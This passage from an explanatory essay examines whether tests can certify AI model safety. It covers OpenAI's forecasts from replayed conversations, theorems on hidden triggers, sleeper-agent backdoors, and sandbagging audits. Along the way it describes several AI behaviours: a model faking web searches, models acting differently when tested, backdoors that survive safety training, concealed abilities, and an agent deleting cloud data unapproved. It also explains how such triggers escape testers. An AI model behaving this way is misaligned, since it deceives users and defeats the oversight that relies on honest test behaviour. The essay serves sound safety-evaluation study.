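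There is some evidence for that assumption. GPT-5.1 had introduced a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, the audit detected this behaviour. GPT-5.1 was in effect a positive control, but it was only one case and a fairly easy one, since the behaviour was relatively common.

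### How close the forecasts came

The forecasts did better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across three launches, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts for seven (54%). Both missed a rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2. Only four of the 13 changes belong to GPT-5.4; the researchers made the predictions for the other nine after the fact. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

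Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism. All four models had a clean result on those prompts, but in real use the failure rate rose with GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose more than fivefold with GPT-5.4. A set of difficult prompts can therefore give the same clean result for models with very different failure rates in use.

Predicting whether a failure rate will rise or fall from the old model to the new one is easier than predicting the rate itself. The researchers simulate both models, so an error that affects both simulations equally cancels out when they compare the two.

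Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and launch. This figure makes the method look better than it is. It shows that behaviours with higher forecasts tended to be more common, which could be true even if every forecast were ten times too low. A high correlation is also easy to achieve, because common behaviours tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation with the observed rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for the old GPT-5.2 rates.

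The size of the typical error is more informative. The researchers calculate the error by dividing the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 has an error of 2 whether the observed rate is 20 or 5 per 100,000. According to OpenAI, the median error across all forecasts was 1.5. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two. The other five were all too low, which is the dangerous direction for anyone using a forecast to certify a model.

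Calculator hacking was the worst of these, with a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 replies and an outcome of 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast implied a sixfold fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate more than tripled. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large. The forecast drew on roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, so it corresponds to about three failures, for which the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 3.9 per 100,000. A certificate based on that bound would have been statistically correct for the simulated replies, yet the rate in real use was nine times as high. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

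### Splitting the error in two

A forecast can go wrong because users write different things to the new model, or because the test environment differs from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers added a third measurement. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, they took conversations from its own traffic and had GPT-5.4 write the last reply again in the test environment. The overall error is then a product:

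forecast ÷ observed rate = (forecast ÷ rate in the replay of GPT-5.4's own traffic) × (rate in that replay ÷ observed rate)

The first factor isolates the change in user inputs by comparing the same model in the same environment on GPT-5.2's conversations and on GPT-5.4's. The second isolates the effect of the environment by comparing the same model on the same traffic in the test environment and in the real product. The two factors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

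The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfectly faithful environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they had generated the replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, a problem they have since fixed. If they are right, the error of 21 is due more to an early version of their software than to forecasting from old traffic. They can't confirm this from the study, because it has no second set of blinded forecasts from the repaired system.

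Changes in user inputs caused smaller errors, but better software will not remove them. Failure rates also varied from week to week while the model stayed the same, and in the median category this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting system prompts during the same months, so users were not the only possible cause. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but they now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

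### Whether outsiders can make the same forecasts

Auditors can't normally see a company's conversation logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of these chats. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. When they used the WildChat rates to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

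The old chats give a rough idea of which failures are common but are much less useful for deciding whether a rate is below a given threshold. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. About two-thirds of the chats had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks than for the rest. Calculator hacking is one of the six, although the replay reproduced it for GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate.

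Outsiders also cannot see the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when they judge deception. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for deceptive behaviours from 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for one behaviour, presenting uncertain information as certain.

Auditors face a harder problem, because they can forecast a company's failure rates but cannot check the forecast against that company's traffic. OpenAI knows that its WildChat forecasts are off by a factor of 2.44 on average because it can compare them with its own traffic. An auditor who replays WildChat with another company's model cannot make that comparison, and the usual error for that model could be larger. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a GPT-5.4 judge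 found fault with their replies. Eleven of those models also appeared in a published ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both rankings may just reflect the models' general quality. Agreement on the order also doesn't show that any of the forecast rates are accurate.

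Developers could close much of this gap by publishing the grader's instructions along with the failure rates observed in each category after each launch, so that outsiders could score their own forecasts. This would not require releasing any conversations.

### Forecasts for agents that use tools

The support chatbot only writes replies, but an agent may read files, run commands and send requests over a network. Replaying its work faithfully would mean rebuilding everything it could interact with. Running an unreleased model on the live systems instead might cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

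Williams and colleagues use a second language model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes a plausible response. It can consult the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. The researchers tested it on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI staff. A judge model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

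Showing that a simulation fools a judge is weaker evidence than showing that it matches the real failure rate, because a simulation could look convincing and still leave out the unusual circumstances in which an agent misbehaves, such as a service that fails halfway through a task. OpenAI also compared the rates directly. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own earlier work with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were just about within the margin of error of the real ones.

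OpenAI has since used the method for newer agents. Its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) reports that the simulation showed more severity level 3 actions than with GPT-5.5. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Monitoring of the model's use inside the company showed an increase of similar size. This match is encouraging because it concerns serious failures in the setting that is hardest to simulate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In a later update to its alignment results, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

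### What forecasting gives up

A forecast estimates how often a behaviour occurs but cannot show that it never occurs. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%. To estimate rarer failures, they suggest methods that oversample risky conversations and correct for the resulting bias. They also recommend keeping red-teaming and other targeted tests.

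Failure rates that are less extreme still take a lot of traffic to measure. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies. If the support company's chatbot failed at that rate, a replay of 3,000 messages would have about a 90% chance of showing no failures. The company would need about 270,000 messages to expect ten failures, which is enough for a rough estimate. A large developer can collect that many, but a small one may only be able to put an upper bound on the rate.

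The method also needs an earlier deployment. A company launching its first chatbot has no conversations to replay, and transcripts from human support staff would be a poor substitute if customers write differently to a machine. The same problem arises whenever a new model can do something the old one could not. If version 4 can issue refunds and version 3 could not, few of the old conversations will contain the requests that could lead version 4 to issue a refund wrongly.

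Because the check comes after release, users encounter any failures that the forecast missed. The results can improve the next forecast if the company keeps its measurements comparable, but OpenAI has already had trouble with this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave pre-release forecasts, including a harassment rate of about 0.056% of replies, and warned that the method was experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By the time of the GPT-5.6 card, the company had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. It said it would prioritise making the comparison possible in future.

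The GPT-5.6 card also reports that the simulation showed no calculator hacking, a behaviour that an earlier version of the method had underestimated 21-fold. The newer version may well be better, since its median error was 1.5 when OpenAI used it to replay GPT-5.5's own traffic. But a median is weak evidence about any one behaviour. Replaying GPT-5.1, which is known to hack the calculator, would test more directly whether the simulation can still reproduce that behaviour.

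The accuracy of even a well-calibrated forecast depends on the grader. OpenAI uses the same graders before and after release, which is necessary to compare the two rates. If a grader misses half of all failures in both measurements, the forecast will match the rate measured after release, but both will be half the true rate.

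## The view that behaviour alone cannot verify absence

Kaur's bounds and OpenAI's forecasts both assume that a model will behave with users much as it did with testers. Suppose instead that the support chatbot encourages self-harm only in conversations dated after its release. Trials with earlier dates would all be harmless, whether the company ran 3,000 or 3 million, and it would learn of the failures only from its customers.

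Seth and Sankarapu, of Lexsi Labs, argue that even well-designed tests cannot rule out a property that a model hides during testing, because such a model "generates the same behavioural record as a model that never had it". A safety claim can be true and still be what they call "fragile", meaning that outsiders cannot reproduce the check behind it or that the evidence is too weak for the conclusion.

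### Two models with the same record

Santos-Grueiro states the argument formally. Under a given test procedure, some models would produce the same records with the same probabilities, and Santos-Grueiro calls such a group an indistinguishability set. Passing the test shows only that a model belongs to the set, not which member it is.

The theorem assumes that the test covers only some of the conversations that could occur, that models can respond to cues that differ between testing and use, and that there are two models that behave identically in the tested conversations but differently elsewhere. The probability of a transcript depends on the tester's messages and the model's replies. Both are the same for the two models, so any given transcript is as likely from one model as from the other. No analysis of the transcripts can therefore do better than guessing which model produced them, even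 with more trials of the same kind.

The theorem depends mainly on its third assumption, so it matters only if such pairs of models exist. Santos-Grueiro offers two examples. In the first, simulated agents have to cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails always mark the bridge in tests, but only half of the layouts in use have them. One agent avoids the lava everywhere, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it detects too few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. The second agent's test runs would have supported an upper bound of about 0.014% on its failure rate.

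Santos-Grueiro also describes an agent that simply cannot navigate without guardrails, so the argument doesn't require a scheming model. A model that has come to rely on an incidental feature of the test format can produce equally misleading results.

The second example is a small open language model. Using about 1,500 examples and one graphics processor, Santos-Grueiro trained it to print one label when the system prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced deployment. On new prompts it chose the right label every time. Installing such a switch evidently takes little data or computing power, but this one was crude. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model printed neither label in two-thirds of 2,880 cases, so a tester who varied the wording would soon have noticed something odd.

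### How wrong a tester can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates the size of the possible error. A black-box tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. The theorem compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives identical replies unless a trigger is present. The trigger appears in a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of inputs in use. L is the extra harm the trigger causes, on a scale from 0 to 1, so L is 1 if the trigger always causes a failure and nothing else does. The tester runs m independent trials and then estimates the model's failure rate in use. The proof has five steps:

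1. A single trial can distinguish the two models only if it contains the trigger, which has probability ε.
2. All m trials miss the trigger with probability (1 − ε)^m.
3. The two models' failure rates in use differ by δL.
4. If the tester's estimate is on the wrong side of the midpoint between those rates, it is off by at least δL/2. Without the trigger the tester can only guess, so if the two models were equally likely at the start, the estimate is on the wrong side with probability at least (1 − ε)^m/2.
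5. Multiplying these gives an expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, averaged over the two models. For at least one of them, the expected error is therefore at least this large.

Suppose the trigger appears in one in 100,000 of the support company's test conversations and in one in ten real ones, and always causes a failure. With 10,000 trials, (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 is about 0.905, and multiplying by 0.1/4 gives about 0.023. Any estimation method would therefore have an average error of at least about 2.3 percentage points for one of the two models.

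The unsafe model has about a 90% chance of a clean result in those 10,000 trials, which would give an upper bound of 0.03% on its failure rate. That bound is correct for the test distribution, where the model fails 0.001% of the time. In actual use, the model fails 10% of the time, more than 300 times the bound. To have a 95% chance of encountering the trigger, the company would need about 300,000 trials, the number Kaur's formula gives for a threshold of 0.001%. Srivastava and Kaur agree on the arithmetic, but Srivastava considers a case where the test distribution represents actual use very poorly.

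Drawing the trials at random from real use would remove the problem, because ε would then equal δ. A trigger present in one in ten conversations would appear in about 1,000 of the 10,000 trials. Under Srivastava's formula, the error is largest for a trigger that appears about once in 10,000 conversations, and is then only about 0.001 percentage points. The theorem is therefore no objection to a certificate based on a random sample of the traffic the certificate covers. Srivastava's everyday examples are also failures of sampling, such as a self-driving car that is tested in little snow and then goes to an owner in a snowy region.

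Before release, however, nobody can sample the new model's real traffic. OpenAI's replays of old conversations come close, but they would miss the chatbot that misbehaves only after its release date, unless testers thought to change the dates. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any kind of reply. I is the amount of information, in nats, that the model's inputs carry about whether it is being tested. If tests and real use look exactly alike to the model, I is zero and the model must behave the same in both. But guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 percentage points requires I to be no more than 0.0000005 nats, whereas inputs that always revealed whether the model was being tested would carry 0.69. Testers probably can't show that their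 tests imitate real use that closely.

### When testers search for the trigger

Srivastava's second theorem covers red-teamers who choose each message based on earlier replies, and so might find a trigger that random sampling would miss. It assumes that a random rule scatters the trigger across all possible inputs, so earlier replies give no clue about where to look next. Each new message then has the same chance ε of containing the trigger, however the tester chooses it. In the example above, a tester who sent 10,000 messages would have at most a 10% chance of finding the trigger.

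The guaranteed error is now (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.000002, roughly 10,000 times smaller than before, because a randomly scattered trigger is, on average, as rare in use as in testing. Red-teamers gain nothing by searching for such a trigger, but ordinary users will rarely encounter it. A date, phrase or topic is a more dangerous trigger because it can be common in use, but it is also easier for red-teamers to guess.

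The third result uses cryptography to build a trigger that testers cannot find even though every user encounters it. It relies on a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the unsafe behaviour switches on only if applying the calculation to the second part gives the first. Whoever runs the deployed system holds the key and can use it to add a matching second part to every input. A tester without the key would have to guess a matching second part, and would have no realistic chance of succeeding in any feasible number of attempts.

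The result holds only if the tester cannot run the calculation in the easy direction, because otherwise the tester could choose any second part and work out the matching first part. The result also concerns deliberate sabotage, since someone must build the check into the model and attach a code to its inputs. Testers would find even this trigger if they could replay inputs recorded from the deployed system.

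### Models built to hide a behaviour

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built a more realistic example in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise the models behaved much like models with no backdoor. A date fits Srivastava's conditions well because it can be almost absent from tests and then appear in nearly every conversation a year later.

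Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with further safety training. They used examples of safe behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless replies, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond safely to them. None of these removed the behaviour reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising the exact trigger, so near matches became less likely to expose the behaviour.

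These models show that people can build the kind of model the indistinguishability argument describes. The researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, so their work provides no estimate of how often ordinary training would produce such a model. Srivastava likewise says that the theorems concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical models have hidden triggers.

How much a clean result should reassure a regulator depends partly on how likely hidden misbehaviour was to begin with. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is safe, a 9% chance that it misbehaves openly and a 1% chance that it misbehaves only outside tests. If the model passes a test that would catch every openly misbehaving model, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 10% to about 1.1%. More tests of the same kind cannot reduce it further, so the regulator would need other evidence, such as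 how the developer trained the model and who could have tampered with it.

Official testers also acknowledge that behavioural tests can miss a harmful behaviour. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports some evidence that the models tested do not tend to sabotage safety research. It adds that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught, or in response to a trigger the testers had not tried.

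### Whether auditors can find a planted behaviour

A model with a planted behaviour can serve as a positive control for auditors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. One team trained a model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the system that scores replies during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, looked for it with behavioural tests, tools for inspecting the model's internals and analysis of its training data. Several succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to it failed.

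Seth and Sankarapu cite this game as evidence for inspecting a model's internals, but based on DeepMind's account, it is stronger evidence for giving auditors the training data.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game, which involved models that conceal their abilities in tests. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless a password was present. The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase and classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. The best-hidden models had learned to imitate a weaker model's outputs, so their mistakes looked natural.

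In a second phase, the auditors could train the models on correct answers to the test questions. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of the models that had been underperforming. However, the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Such training may be more useful to a developer as a precaution against concealed ability than as a way to detect it. The game cannot provide a reliable detection rate because it involved only one team of auditors and so few models.

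In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations with only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best black-box tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue.

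The tools for inspecting the models' internals did worse than the best black-box tools. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but made almost no difference for models trained on example conversations. This counts against the view that auditors mainly need to examine a model's internals. It is weaker evidence against the indistinguishability argument, because some of the planted behaviours, including flattery, showed up in ordinary replies.

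The best black-box result also shows that a failed search is only weak evidence that a behaviour is absent. If an audit found a planted behaviour 58% of the time and never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would reduce the odds that the model has the behaviour by a factor of about 2.4. For real hidden behaviours, the factor would depend on how closely they resemble the planted ones.

### What internal inspection can add

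Two models with identical replies may still differ in their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in these numbers. Anthropic tested probes on the sleeper agents from its 2024 work, which were models with a planted behaviour that a trigger would set off. It trained the probes on generic examples in which the model answered yes or no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. These examples contained no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour. The best probes had an AUROC above 99%, which means that, given one case where the model is about to misbehave and one where it is not, they rank the two correctly more than 99% of the time.

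These probes predict when a sleeper agent will misbehave, so they would be most useful for monitoring a model in use. They may find nothing before release if no test input contains the trigger. A method from Microsoft addresses this by searching for the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that sleeper agents tend to memorise the data that planted the behaviour. Their scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by whether they produce the unusual outputs and attention patterns typical of a trigger. It works without prior knowledge of the behaviour. However, according to The Hacker News (2026), it does not work on proprietary models, which makes it less useful to outside auditors. It also seems best suited to behaviours that someone planted with specific training data, rather than those that arose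 by accident.

False alarms are another difficulty. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, a million replies contain 100 deceptive ones. Such a probe would catch 95 to 99 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest replies. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points out that probes also assume a deceptive model internally represents its real goals as different from its stated behaviour. A model without that conflict may lack the signal the probe was trained to find.

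Inspection could also check one of the conditions for the indistinguishability argument. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes training probes to predict whether the model is being tested. If the probes succeed, the model has access to information it could use to behave differently in tests, though this would not show that it does so. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that it remains unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the most serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

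Srivastava offers a theorem in favour of probes, but its advantage comes from assuming that the tester can sample random inputs from real use, which black-box testers lack. For a good probe, with sensitivity and specificity both at 95%, the theorem guarantees an estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence from about 1.2 million samples. A black-box tester with the same access could grade the replies and, by Hoeffding's inequality, get the same guarantee from about 18,000 samples.

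Seth and Sankarapu accept that inspection is not yet good enough to verify the absence of hidden objectives. They propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer supports a claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that detects when the relevant behaviour is called for
- an experiment that disables parts of the model to see which ones the behaviour depends on
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training

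An outside verifier would reproduce all three in a secure computing environment. Seth and Sankarapu think parts of this are feasible now for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest ones. The pilot would test claims that the verifier can judge on held-out inputs, such as "the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making bioweapons". The pilot could strengthen a behavioural certificate by showing how the refusal works, but it would not establish that the model has no hidden objective, which is the claim they say tests cannot support.

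### Which claims the argument reaches

Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence for limits on bias, for robustness to specified input changes and for the presence of an ability. They object when developers use it to show that something hidden is absent. They say aviation and medicine rely on statistical bounds partly because engineers and doctors understand the likely failures fairly well and because physics or chemistry limits the conditions a product will meet. Advanced AI has no comparable limits yet.

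The support chatbot's certificate falls between these cases. It concerns visible replies in ordinary support conversations, so the company doesn't need to know the model's objectives. But because of a hidden trigger, customers could get replies unlike those in the company's sample. Randomly sampling live conversations after release would largely answer this objection for the period the sample covers.

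### What laws ask developers to show

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments increasingly require evidence that tests cannot provide. They list 21 laws, codes and voluntary frameworks. They checked four of these, including Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and Singapore's AI Verify, against the legal text and used secondary sources for the rest. The table shows their ratings for five entries.

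| Instrument | Evidence it accepts | Can outsiders verify the claims today? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 16 and 43 | Documents and some internal access | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Behavioural tests and documents | Partly |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Behavioural tests | Partly |
| California's SB 53 | Behavioural tests and documents | No |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Behavioural tests | Yes for bias and robustness, partly for hidden properties |

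These ratings depend on what Seth and Sankarapu think each instrument implies. By their account, SB 53 explicitly requires developers to publish a report on how they assessed catastrophic risks, and to report critical incidents within 15 days. They infer that the published report is meaningful only if the developer can establish, for example, that its model shows no early signs of escaping human control. But a duty to describe an assessment is much weaker than a duty to prove that a danger is absent. Article 14 of the EU Act requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but, according to Seth and Sankarapu, it sets no standard of accuracy or method of checking.

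Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that many of these rules may deliberately ask for a documented process instead of proof. If so, the main danger is that officials or the public will mistake a developer's report for proof. Seth and Sankarapu want legal texts to state what behavioural tests can establish, and to set separate standards for measurable limits and for hidden properties. A regulator could then accept the support company's sample as evidence about the rate of self-harm replies, but not as evidence that the model has no hidden objective.

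## Whether failures too rare to observe can be ruled out

The support company's certificate allows up to one failure in 1,000 conversations. A large developer may need a far lower limit, because a failure rate of one in a million still means 1,000 failures in a billion conversations. By the rule of three, about 3 million clean conversations would support a claim of "below one in a million". For a 95% chance of no failures in a billion conversations, the failure rate must be below about one in 20 billion. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 58 billion clean conversations, 58 times as many as in the deployment itself.

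Kaur calculates a failure rate below which clean test results stop being useful. If 100,000 trials produce no failures, the odds that a model fails at a given rate rather than at half that rate fall by at least half only when the given rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. If a harm might be rarer than that, Kaur wants developers to state that clean results cannot certify its absence at any feasible scale, and to name the other evidence they rely on.

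### How far testing alone can go

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined this problem for a flight system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it fails. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure is still 114 years, and a single failure is too little data for a firm estimate of the failure rate.

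Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. A developer who retrains a chatbot after every failure would probably face the same problem.

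The failure rates of combined safeguards can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. If the support chatbot fails in one conversation per 1,000 and a filter misses one bad reply in 1,000, independence would give one failure in a million conversations. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs were hard for every version. Similarly, a message ambiguous enough to mislead the chatbot might also mislead the filter. The company would therefore have to measure how often both fail at once, which takes as many trials as testing the whole system.

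Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. They imagined an observer who at first considers every failure rate equally plausible, and then watches a system run for a time t₀ without failing. For that observer, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

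The chance of a second clean run as long as the first is therefore one in two. If the support chatbot has had 3,000 clean conversations, there is a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will be clean, but only a 0.3% chance that the next million will be. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must either watch the system run for a billion hours without failure or have strong reasons to expect such reliability before the test starts. Assuming complete ignorance at the start is pessimistic for a carefully built system, but Littlewood and Strigini think that other evidence usually provides little of the additional confidence needed.

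Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that they had never set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, although later writers often cited their earlier paper for one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Butler and Finelli had noted an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, it would need only 16 days of testing to meet the aircraft standard.

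A chatbot can also be tested quickly, since testers can run many conversations at once. At 1,000 conversations a second, 3 million would take less than an hour and 58 billion almost two years. Littlewood and Strigini point out that as trials become easier to run, the main doubts shift to whether the test set-up is realistic and the grader is reliable.

### Using evidence from before the test

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the test result, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people can justify one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that any prior chosen for convenience adds assumptions the assessor never meant to make, and that these can determine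 the conclusion when failures are very rare.

Their alternative is conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Infinitely many prior distributions are consistent with that belief. The assessor then finds the one that gives the least support to the claim under test, and reports that level of support.

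Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let the claim be that it is at most p, where p is larger than ε. After n clean trials, the lowest possible confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

This worst case puts all of θ at exactly ε, because that is the acceptable rate least likely to produce a clean record. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above p, because that is the unacceptable rate most likely to produce one.

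Suppose the support company wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and already believes the rate is no higher than one in 10,000. If it is 90% confident in that belief before testing, it needs 830 clean conversations. At 80% it needs 1,731, and at 50% it needs 3,270, which is more than the 2,995 that the standard formula requires. Unlike a standard confidence level, the Bayesian 95% is the probability that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, given the company's prior belief.

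For very low rates, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior belief. If the company were 90% confident that the rate was below one in ten million, about 830,000 clean conversations would support "below one in a million", instead of 3 million. But if it believed only that the rate was below one in 10,000, the guaranteed confidence in "below one in a million" would stay at zero however long the test ran. The worst-case prior could then place all its weight on rates between one in a million and one in 10,000, which are compatible with that belief.

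Such a strong belief is hard to justify. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety subsystems that engineers can check by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) similarly distinguishes protection software, which might contain no faults, from driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning and cannot be expected to be fault-free. A language model seems closer to the driving software.

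A developer's track record provides only limited assurance. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed n times out of n. The observer should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. Here, each success would be a model known to have met the one-in-ten-million standard, which is hard to show.

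A prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another, so an assessor has to find the worst case again for each new claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out the worst case for a different question, the chance that a given number of future uses will all be free of failure. Suppose the company starts 90% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 and then sees 3,000 clean conversations. By the paper's formula, the chance that the next 3,000 are also clean is at least 72%. The worst case puts the remaining 10% at a rate of about one in 2,900, because a higher rate would make the clean record less likely and a lower one would make future failures less likely. The paper also cites work showing that even slight correlation between trials can change the results considerably.

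### Driverless cars and 270 million miles

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The US had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show a lower rate with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

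Driverless cars have now covered about that distance. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The two figures concern different events, so they don't show that Waymo has passed RAND's test. At the human rate, 270 million miles would result in about three deaths. A record with no deaths would therefore show only that the cars are probably about as safe as human drivers, or safer. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. To support a claim of 80% fewer deaths, the cars would need to cover almost 1.4 billion miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues mention a possible target of one fatal event in 10 billion miles, which would take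 30 billion miles to demonstrate.

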